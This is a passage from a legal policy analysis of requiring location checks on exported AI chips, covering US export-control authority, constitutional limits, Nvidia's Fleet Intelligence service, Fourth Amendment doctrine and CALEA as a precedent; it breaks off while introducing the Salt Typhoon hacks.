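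The inspection power is a weaker basis. BIS officials visit foreign buyers to check on exported goods, usually with the host government's cooperation, and a location check would serve the same purpose at lower cost. However, the power to send an inspector doesn't obviously include the power to make an owner install equipment that reports all year. The power to monitor shipments is closer, but a chip that has been running in the same rack for two years is hard to call a shipment. Commerce would probably cite these powers to support a license condition but not rely on them alone.

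### Chips that stay in the United States

When Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Texas, nobody exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so ECRA gives Commerce almost nothing to regulate. BIS regulations describe all goods in the United States as subject to export rules, but this means only that exporting them later may require a license, not that BIS can regulate their domestic use. The remote-access rule has the same limit, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas is using hardware that never left the country. This is one reason Congress might still want to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

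Export law reaches some conduct inside the United States, but not in a way that would support an order to put a monitoring mechanism in every American chip. Someone who sells chips to a Texas buyer, knowing that the buyer plans to smuggle them to China, is liable for helping, and BIS can demand the seller's records. Giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code counts as an export even inside the United States, but someone who rents a chip does not usually receive its design. The Commerce Department can also restrict what Americans do to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, wherever they do it.

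Commerce might try to reach domestic chips indirectly, by granting export licenses only to chipmakers that put locators in all their products. Its best argument would be that smugglers also buy chips in the United States. But it would be using export licenses to regulate domestic sales, which Congress left out of ECRA, and a court would probably be more skeptical of this than of any condition on the exported chips themselves.

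### Statutory authority after the tariff ruling

If Commerce issued a rule under ECRA requiring location verification on all exported AI chips, an exporter could argue that Congress had never authorized it. Charter-boat operators made that argument when they defeated a Commerce Department rule requiring trackers on their boats. ECRA does not mention devices that report from inside a product after delivery. Congress has also spent more than a year debating a bill to require location checks, which might suggest that Commerce cannot already require them. But courts usually give little weight to pending bills, because members of Congress may want to force an agency to use a power it already has.

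*Loper Bright* would help the exporter less than it would in most regulatory cases. The Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA exempts most export decisions. A judge would probably still interpret ECRA independently, since the Court also described interpreting statutes as the ordinary work of judges. But the Court recognized that Congress can deliberately leave decisions to an agency, and ECRA does so by letting Commerce set license conditions and take other necessary measures. The Court also said that an agency's reading deserves more respect if it is longstanding and consistent. Commerce has attached conditions to licenses for decades, but for 17 years it told cloud companies that the export rules did not cover them.

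The exporter would next invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court demanded clear congressional authorization in *West Virginia v. EPA*. It could easily show economic significance, since AI chips are now one of the world's most valuable products, but it would have more trouble showing that Commerce was claiming an unfamiliar power. In *West Virginia*, the Court objected that an environmental agency was trying to restructure the electricity industry with a little-used provision. Commerce, by contrast, would be using ECRA's central provisions to control the kind of transaction that Congress wrote them for. Requiring a location check on a licensed chip seems well within that power, but requiring continuous metering of a foreign company's computing would be a more novel claim of authority.

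*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) increases the risk that the government would lose under the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, refusing to exempt tariffs from it even though they affect foreign affairs. Three more justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. An exporter could similarly argue that Commerce's general power over exports does not include the power to require monitoring.

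The comparison is limited. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress and which Congress usually authorizes explicitly. Monitoring is an ordinary part of enforcing a license, and ECRA expressly mentions conditions, information and inspection. *Learning Resources* would be a greater obstacle if Commerce used ECRA to raise money or to do something with little connection to exports.

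Most courts have sided with the government on export controls. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, concludes that judges will generally uphold any export decision with a legitimate national security purpose. Its main example is *FedEx v. Department of Commerce*. FedEx had carried packages containing restricted goods, and Commerce fined it without having to prove that FedEx knew what was inside. FedEx complained that the rules forced it to police packages on an almost unlimited scale, which even its sophisticated screening system could not do perfectly. A federal trial court ruled that purely economic burdens did not involve a fundamental right, and that it was rational to hold carriers to a strict standard. FedEx lost again on appeal in 2022.

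The FedEx rulings are a bad precedent for a chipmaker whose main complaint is the cost of monitoring. They are less useful for predicting how courts would treat a new device mandate, because they came before *Loper Bright* and *Learning Resources*, and because Commerce was holding FedEx responsible for specific illegal shipments, not requiring it to redesign its equipment. Cremean also points to ECRA's stated policy that the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after fully considering their effect on the US economy. One can argue from that language that ECRA limits Commerce to narrowly targeted controls, especially when the United States acts without its allies. Judges have rarely treated such policy statements as enforceable limits, but they could use them to interpret an unclear power narrowly.

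### Rules without notice and comment

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain their decision. BIS instead put the remote-access rule into effect first and invited comments until January 19, 2027. Johnson reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping advance notice. This was probably lawful, because ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act covers notice and comment as well as judicial review.

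BIS (2026) announced that the rule was the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed it. Without the exemption, this might have been a problem, because a challenger could have asked whether BIS had exercised its own judgment and whether its stated reasons were the real ones. But probably no court could hear an exporter's complaint on those grounds about an ECRA rule.

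A company could instead wait to challenge the rule until the government accused it of a violation. BIS generally has to offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and a criminal defendant can argue that a regulation went beyond the statute. Few companies would risk prosecution or the loss of their export licenses to make that argument.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a smaller obstacle, and the ECRA exemption does not remove it. The Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people, including electronically. A rule that made chips or their owners report locations would almost certainly need this approval. Without it, an owner could use its absence as a defense against a penalty for not reporting. Commerce routinely gets such approvals, however, so the requirement would delay a monitoring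 program without stopping it.

### Fees and the ban on export taxes

The Constitution limits how the government can charge exporters for location checks, because it says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can't waive this ban for reasons of national security. The government may still charge a genuine fee for a service, and the courts have had to distinguish such fees from taxes.

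In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld a charge of 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco bound for export. The stamp showed that the tobacco was exempt from a domestic tax, and the charge was the same regardless of the quantity or value of the tobacco in the package. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbor charge on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The Court rejected the government's argument that the charge was a fee for using the ports, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much harbor service a ship needs.

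A flat charge to cover the cost of location verification would resemble the tobacco stamp. The server network described earlier would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if it checked a million chips. A 25 percent charge on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500, which has no plausible connection to the cost of checking its location. Commerce would have difficulty collecting even the small fee under current law, because ECRA forbids charges for processing license applications. It could avoid the problem by requiring exporters to buy the service from a private company, or Congress could authorize a fee.

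The 25 percent figure comes from President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. A direct charge on those exports would be very hard to defend, so the government instead imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports of certain advanced computing commodities to China and Macau* (2026) explains that the tariff would presumably apply to chips brought in for the required laboratory test. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip might enter the United States, incur the tariff, pass its test and then go to China.

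The Constitution does allow import tariffs, but an exporter could argue that this one works as an export tax, because the chips would not have entered the country if the export license had not required it. That argument seems fairly strong, but the companies best placed to make it also want the licenses. *Learning Resources* gives the argument some support, since the Court noted that reading "regulate" to include taxing would have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids, as well as imports.

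### Chips made abroad

Many AI chips go from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. American export law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made product can be subject to US controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced AI chip meets this test, because chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines. The rule for advanced computing also depends on the type of product, so it covers powerful AI chips and computers but not every laptop from the same factory. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November, as Morrison Foerster notes. Without that scope, a location requirement would not apply to much of the chip trade.

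International law allows a country to regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its citizens elsewhere. It is less clear that a US rule may bind a Taiwanese manufacturer selling to a Malaysian buyer. The usual justification is the protective principle, under which a country may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its national security. World trade rules restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. In a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel found that governments have wide freedom to define those interests but must do so in good faith.

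US practice is most open to criticism on good faith. Since 2020, the United States has used some versions of the foreign direct product rule to stop blacklisted companies from buying ordinary goods made with the help of American technology. In 2023, Commerce reached a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to the Chinese company Huawei of foreign-made drives that normally require no license. Washington also agreed, in a trade deal with China, to suspend a rule that extended the blacklist to thousands of affiliated companies. That makes it harder to argue that security alone required the rule. These criticisms apply less to AI chips, because BIS has identified the chips themselves as a risk. Controls on them therefore have a much clearer connection to security than a ban on selling disk drives to Huawei.

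A foreign owner would have trouble using international law to challenge the rule in a US court. Under a principle from *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), judges try to interpret an unclear statute so that it doesn't violate international law. A challenger could argue that ECRA covers only items already under US jurisdiction, and that Commerce cannot enlarge that jurisdiction by regulation. But ECRA expressly covers foreign persons, reexports and transfers inside foreign countries, so it may not be unclear enough for the principle to matter. If Congress has clearly authorized a rule, a US court will apply it even if it breaks international law.

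Foreign courts have no such obligation. In 1982, the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary, cited the ban as its reason for not delivering 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. A court in The Hague found that international law did not support the ban and ordered Sensor to deliver. A Malaysian data center could face the same conflict if a local court ordered it to keep serving a Chinese customer that BIS had told it to drop.

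Location verification raises a further problem, because a government generally may not enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent. BIS needs Malaysia's permission to send an inspector into a data center there. If BIS sent messages directly to the chips, Malaysia might object that this was also an inspection. BIS would have a better answer to that objection if the exporter ran the checks under its sales contract and reported only the failures.

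## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and location data held by companies

Nvidia already has a system that could run such checks. Fleet Intelligence is a free service that monitors the company's data-center chips, or GPUs, and estimates where they are. The service has been optional so far, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

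Because a private company collects this data, the Fourth Amendment may not apply to the collection, depending on how involved the government is. If BIS later asks Nvidia for the records, it also matters whether a chip's owner has any right to privacy in them.

### What the service collects

An owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent sends readings to Nvidia over the internet, including each GPU's power use, temperature, errors and utilization (roughly, how busy it is). Nvidia's code repository for the agent also lists the server's processor, disk and network use. According to Nvidia's technical description from May 2026, the agent only reads data and cannot change how a server is set up. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so owners can check what it sends. The readings are meant for maintenance, but they are also a rough form of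 usage metering.

Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, the service also checks that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A dishonest owner could presumably pass off another machine as an H100 more easily than as a newer chip.

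Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the service estimates location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, says the service uses the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address. Such estimates usually get the country right but often the city wrong. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Nvidia combines the delay with readings from the server to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. It is unclear whether the GPU itself signs each timed reply. If it doesn't, a machine at an approved site might be able to reply on behalf of chips elsewhere.

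The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers are also unlikely to install it. It is more useful for noticing when a known customer's enrolled chips move or stop reporting. Even then, Nvidia could not switch them off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that the software only observes, though Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how smuggled chips had reached China.

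### What cloud providers have to accept

Nvidia called the service optional when it first described it in 2025. In the same post, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The new requirement is consistent with that statement because Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs, but installing it will no longer be optional for some customers.

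Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The announcement also leaves out many buyers, such as a foreign university that runs its own chips or an American neocloud. Nvidia no longer owns the chips it has sold, so its main leverage over a neocloud is the supply of new ones. It can also offer commercial privileges. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join the monitoring program to become official partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois seller with a hub in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

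The terms customers accept matter legally because someone who validly consents to a search can't object to it later. Under Nvidia's general cloud agreement, a customer accepts the terms by registering for a service or using it. If the same agreement governs Fleet Intelligence, a neocloud could accept it without negotiating or signing anything. But agreeing that Nvidia may process data is different from agreeing that BIS may see it, so a clause about disclosure to the government would make the consent much clearer.

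Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests the customer produces the evidence, perhaps by downloading a report from the dashboard and giving it to an auditor. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the records are used in BIS audits but does not describe a direct connection between Nvidia and BIS. BIS could also ask Nvidia for the data on Nvidia's servers, and the customer might never find out.

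### When a private search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that examines a customer's data for its own purposes does not violate it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already found. By the same reasoning, if Nvidia noticed on its own that a customer's chips were in Shenzhen, the Fourth Amendment would not stop it from telling BIS.

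However, the government cannot avoid the Constitution by having a company search for it. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. Federal rules required railroads to conduct these tests after serious accidents and allowed them to do so after certain lesser incidents and safety violations. The government argued that the optional tests were private actions by the railroads.

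The Supreme Court disagreed, because the government had done much more than allow the tests. Its rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented them, and railroads could not bargain away their power to test. Regulators had a right to some of the results, and a worker who refused a test had to stop doing the job. The Court took this as evidence that the government had encouraged and participated in the testing, so the Fourth Amendment applied. The government still won, because the Court found the tests reasonable for safety, even without a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker.

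Fleet Intelligence has little of this official support. No regulation requires it or overrides a customer's contract to allow it. BIS can demand exporters' records under its ordinary powers, but it has no special right to this data. A neocloud that refuses to install the agent breaks no law, though it may have trouble buying more chips.

A chip owner would therefore have to rely on informal pressure, and there was plenty of it. Nvidia made its announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, where lawmakers wanted answers about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the new policies were a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also said it was working with Congress and the administration to combat smuggling, and that its new national security team would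 engage with the intelligence community.

Lower courts usually ask whether the government knew about a private search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or serve its own interests. Nvidia's motives are mixed. It built the tool to help customers maintain their equipment, and it has business reasons to prevent diversion, including its legal liability. But it has openly described the new requirement as a way to combat smuggling.

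Two lines of cases suggest how a court might treat Fleet Intelligence under the Fourth Amendment. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they find, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that AOL's scanning for such images was still a private search. In *United States v. Davis* (1973), another appeals court applied the Fourth Amendment to an airline employee's search of a passenger's briefcase because federal officials had helped to design and run a nationwide program of airport searches. Fleet Intelligence currently looks more like AOL's scanning. It would look more like the airport program if officials began to decide which customers Nvidia should monitor, what data it should collect or how often.

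A chip owner would find it especially hard to base a Fourth Amendment claim on pressure from members of Congress. Members who ask tough questions at a hearing are not ordering anyone to do anything, and threatening to pass a law is a normal part of politics. The owner would also have to show that the pressure caused the monitoring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a First Amendment case, people whose posts had been restricted by social media companies sued to stop federal officials from pressuring those companies. The Supreme Court threw out the case, largely because the companies had often made similar decisions on their own. Nvidia likewise had its tool before the November crisis, although it had not required anyone to use it.

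The argument would be much stronger if Congress passed the Chip Security Act and Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply. The government could reply that exporters could choose an audit instead, but some of the tests in *Skinner* were also optional for the railroads. If Commerce also told Nvidia what to report, a court would probably treat the monitoring as the government's.

Most of the neoclouds that Nvidia's requirement covers are foreign companies with few Fourth Amendment rights, so this argument would rarely help them. It is more useful to an American company such as Lambda, a neocloud that tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release, but Lambda does not have to use the service.

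### Getting the records from Nvidia

If Nvidia collects the data privately and BIS later wants a copy, the government can argue under the third-party doctrine that it doesn't need a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same rule to the phone numbers a person had dialed.

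*Miller* is particularly useful to the government because the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep such records. The customer argued that this requirement made the bank an agent of the government. The Court replied that even if it did, the government had not intruded on his rights, because the records contained only information he had exposed to the bank. A chip owner could therefore win the argument under *Skinner* and still lose if the owner had no protected interest in the location data.

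The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, might protect the owner better than the Constitution would. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and it generally bars them from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. The government needs a warrant or a court order to compel most records other than basic account details. To get the order, it must give specific reasons to believe that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, and a routine BIS audit is not one.

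No court appears to have decided whether the act applies to a service like Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could argue that it is monitoring its own products, not offering data processing to the public. It could also avoid the problem by getting each customer's consent, which is another reason for a clear disclosure clause.

### From a car to a phone

The Supreme Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine in cases about tracking people. These cases are the best authority for a chip owner who objects to location monitoring, though their reasoning often concerns the intimate details of a person's life.

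In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. Five justices concluded that this was a search because the police had physically trespassed on the car to get information. An overlapping group of five thought tracking him for that long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The trespass argument could help a chip's owner because it depends on property, not on how personal the information is. The majority in *Jones* distinguished *Karo*, the case about the beeper in the can of ether, because the suspect in *Karo* received the can with the beeper already inside. A locator that comes with a new chip resembles the can, while a government-ordered retrofit to a chip someone already owned would be more like the tracker on the car in *Jones*. However, the majority also said that merely sending electronic signals, without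 a trespass, would remain a question of privacy. It's uncertain whether a firmware update counts as a trespass, but an agent that the owner installs voluntarily almost certainly doesn't.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained at least seven days of these records, and refused to apply the third-party doctrine. It reasoned that a phone follows its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and that people don't really choose to share this information, because modern life is hardly possible without a phone. The Court did not address other business records that happen to reveal location, or collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, a category that might well include export controls.

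The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police had obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for phones near the scene. Google's Location History service recorded each user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users within 150 meters of the credit union. The police narrowed the list to nine users and then to three, and Google identified those three, including Okello Chatrie.

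The Court held that the police carried out a search when they obtained this data from Google, because a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy in his cell-phone location information". Five justices joined the opinion, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant had made the search reasonable back to the appeals court.

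### Chips that stay where they are

Most of the majority's reasoning in *Chatrie* does not apply to a data-center chip. A phone's location over two hours might reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. A chip usually stays in the same rack for years, so a thousand location checks would reveal little more than one. An approved address that the owner has already given to the exporter is also hardly private. The checks would reveal something new mainly if the chip moved, and an export regulator is entitled to ask about that.

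The chip's owner also shares the data more deliberately than a phone user does. The Court doubted that phone users understand what they share when they respond to Google's repeated prompts to turn on Location History. A neocloud has lawyers, can read the agent's source code, and installs the software on purpose. If Nvidia made installation a condition of buying chips, the owner could argue that Nvidia's market dominance left it no real choice. But businesses can hardly operate without a bank either, and *Miller* is still good law for bank records.

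Corporations have a weaker right to privacy than individuals. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), when it let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to file reports on how they were complying with an order. The Court also said that agencies may check whether a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand for information is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. A request for the location of exported chips would easily meet that standard, and probably no American court would require BIS to get a warrant for it.

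Justice Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie* would be more promising for a chip owner. He would ask whether the government had searched someone's "papers" or "effects", and he cited evidence that "effects" originally included commercial goods. He considered the location records Chatrie's own property partly because the agreement with Google called them his information and let him edit, export or delete them. A company whose contract gave it similar rights over its Fleet Intelligence data could make the same argument. It would help a little that Nvidia described the data as "customer managed" in its 2025 post. But no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. Justice Alito objected in dissent that even if Chatrie owned the files, he did not own the historical facts about where he had been, and a court could object similarly about a chip's past locations.

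The utilization and power readings support a stronger privacy claim because they reveal what the owner or its customers are doing. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city's recording of each home's electricity use every 15 minutes was a search, since the pattern could show what people did inside. The court upheld the program because the city used the data to run its electric grid and not to prosecute anyone, but warned that more frequent readings or easier police access might change the result. Data centers would probably get less protection than homes, but a court that accepted a daily location check might still object to BIS collecting a continuous record of every GPU's workload.

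BIS might also ask Nvidia a broader question, such as which chips had ever reported from a certain part of Malaysia. That would resemble a geofence search because it would start with a place and include owners nobody suspected. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* pointed out before the *Chatrie* ruling that no federal statute directly restricts such "reverse searches". *Chatrie* now limits them for phones, but a court could easily treat a list of machines differently. The owners would have a stronger objection if BIS also asked which customers had used those machines.

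In July 2025, Google began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its own servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Nvidia could similarly leave detailed readings with chip owners and collect only the result of each location check. BIS would then have to ask the owner for anything more, and the owner would at least know about the request and could contest it.

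## CALEA, the law that made telephone networks ready for wiretaps

The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), passed by Congress in 1994, requires telephone companies to build surveillance capability into their equipment and leave it idle until an official has legal authority to ask for a particular customer's calls. It is probably the closest American precedent for requiring monitoring mechanisms in AI chips. Companies and privacy groups have fought over how regulators applied the law, but it has lasted more than thirty years, and the limits Congress wrote into it probably help explain why.

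### Why Congress passed it

On the old telephone network, police with a wiretap order could attach their equipment to the copper wires that ran to a suspect's home. By the early 1990s, new technology had made this harder. A forwarded call might never pass over the suspect's own line, and a cellular system could handle only a limited number of wiretaps at once. The FBI told Congress about 183 cases in which technical obstacles had kept police from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounted this history in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000).

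The authority police need depends on what they want to collect. To listen to calls, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of a list of crimes. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. To record the numbers a phone dials, with a device called a pen register, an officer only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. CALEA changed neither standard, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote that police would have "no more and no less access to information" than before.

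### What a carrier must be able to do

Under section 103(a), a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's. It must be able to do the same for call-identifying information, which includes the numbers at each end of a call, and to deliver both to a location outside its premises. It must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the government has no authority to intercept.

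A carrier installs the wiretapping capability once, for all its customers, but the government needs "a court order or other lawful authorization" for each wiretap. That authority comes from other laws, mainly the wiretap statute of 1968 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. If agents lack it, the carrier doesn't have to give them anything.

Congress was already wary of location tracking in 1994. Section 103(a)(2) bars an officer who has only a pen register order from using it to learn a customer's location, except for what the phone number reveals.

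### Limits on the government

Under section 103(b)(1), CALEA gives law enforcement agencies no power to dictate the design of equipment or to stop a carrier or manufacturer from adopting a new feature. Section 103(b)(2) exempts private networks and "information services", a category that includes stored files and electronic messaging.

Under section 103(b)(3), a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress thus took no side in the argument over whether companies must keep a key for the government. The Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption device, had already started that argument, and Apple's dispute with the FBI later revived it.

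Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its switching premises, where it routes calls, can begin only with lawful authority and the active involvement of one of its employees. Police therefore cannot turn on a wiretap from their own office, and the employee has a chance to notice that an order is missing or names the wrong customer.

Industry writes the technical standards. Under section 107, a carrier that follows a published standard from an industry body counts as complying with section 103, a protection known as a safe harbor. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, can set its own standard only if someone petitions it because the industry standard is missing or deficient. The FCC's standard must be cost-effective, protect privacy and keep costs down for residential customers.

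If a carrier refuses to comply, the government must go to court. Under section 108, a judge may order compliance only after finding that police have no reasonable alternative and that the carrier can reasonably comply with available technology or could have done so if it had acted in time. Fines can reach $10,000 a day.

### Who paid for the changes

CALEA became law in October 1994, and section 109 treats equipment differently depending on whether a carrier had deployed it by January 1, 1995. The Attorney General could agree to pay all reasonable costs of modifying the older equipment. Without that agreement, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it, significantly upgraded it or made some other major change. Section 110 authorized $500 million over four fiscal years, but Congress still had to appropriate the money.

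Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment, but they knew about the requirement when they bought it. Section 111 gave them four years to comply, and the FCC extended the deadline to June 30, 2000. A carrier could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable" for particular new equipment. If the FCC agreed, the government had to either pay the extra cost or treat the carrier as compliant.

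These provisions left carriers with little basis for a takings claim. The government either paid a carrier's reasonable costs of modifying old equipment or let the carrier leave that equipment alone. A carrier could hardly argue that the law had upset its expectations for new equipment, because it bought that equipment after the law passed. Congress avoided the legally riskiest option, which would have been to order carriers to alter existing switches at their own expense.

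The $500 million was unlikely to cover the whole cost. The FCC later relied on an estimate of $916 million for the basic industry standard, and other estimates reached $4 billion.

### The FBI's punch list

The Telecommunications Industry Association, a standards body, published that basic standard after two years of work and long negotiations with the FBI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove two features from it. The Justice Department and the FBI asked for nine more, which became known as the punch list. The FCC kept both disputed features and added four of the nine in full and two in part. Telephone companies and privacy groups took the case to the D.C. Circuit.

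They challenged the four that the FCC had added in full. These would have required carriers to report every digit a customer dialed after a call connected; who joined, left or was on hold during a conference call; the customer's use of features such as call waiting; and network signals such as busy tones.

The court set aside all four in 2000 because the FCC had failed to justify them, without holding that CALEA ruled them out. The statute defines call-identifying information by a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination. The FCC had used "origin" for things as different as an incoming phone number and a call-waiting tone, and never explained how the word could cover both.

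The FCC's explanation of cost was no better. The four features would have added an estimated $414 million, or 45 percent, to the cost of the basic standard. The FCC considered this increase "not so exorbitant" as to exclude them. When the judges asked whether 90 percent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer could only suppose it was "a line-drawing exercise".

The dialed digits also raised a privacy problem, because people enter bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers after a call connects. The FCC knew this but required carriers to be able to supply every digit to police who had only a pen register order. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the agency had addressed privacy with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying", and the court did not accept this as a substitute for reasoning.

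The two features the privacy group had wanted to remove survived. One identified the antenna tower that a cell phone used at the start and end of a call. The court found this reasonable, partly because the government conceded that it needed more than a pen register order to get the information. The FCC had also rejected a New York police proposal to pinpoint a phone by triangulation throughout a call. The other feature covered data that travels in packets, each containing an address and a piece of the message. Carriers argued that they couldn't separate the address from the message, so police entitled only to addresses would also get content. The court replied that CALEA never requires a carrier to hand over content that the government has no authority to obtain.

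### From telephones to broadband

In 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband internet access and internet phone services. The FCC agreed the next year, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

The challengers, who included universities and civil liberties groups, relied mainly on the exemption for information services. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term in almost the same words as CALEA, and the Supreme Court had upheld that classification.

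The majority answered that CALEA was a different law with a different purpose. Its definition of a carrier includes any transmission or switching service that the FCC finds to be "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if covering it is in the public interest. The law also exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services. The FCC could therefore apply CALEA to the part of broadband that moves data but not to email storage or web hosting. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which *Loper Bright* has since overruled, the judges decided only whether this reading was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

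In dissent, Judge Harry Edwards called the FCC's reading "utter gobbledygook". He argued that CALEA defines an information service as one that works "via telecommunications", so treating the telecommunications part separately would leave nothing for the exemption to cover. If the FCC wanted more power, he wrote, it should ask Congress for a new law. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the ruling went against what Congress intended.

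Edwards has the better argument about the exemption, and the FCC might well lose on that point today. The clause on replacement services is harder to dispute, because Congress expressly left that decision to the FCC, and Congress can still do that under *Loper Bright*.

The extension came without the funding that had eased CALEA's introduction. According to RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*, the FCC ruled in 2006 that carriers could not get reimbursement for reconfiguring their networks. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the extension an unfunded mandate and questioned whether it was needed, since courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005.

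### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

In September 2024, news reports revealed that the Chinese state-sponsored hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American communications companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians such as Donald Trump.

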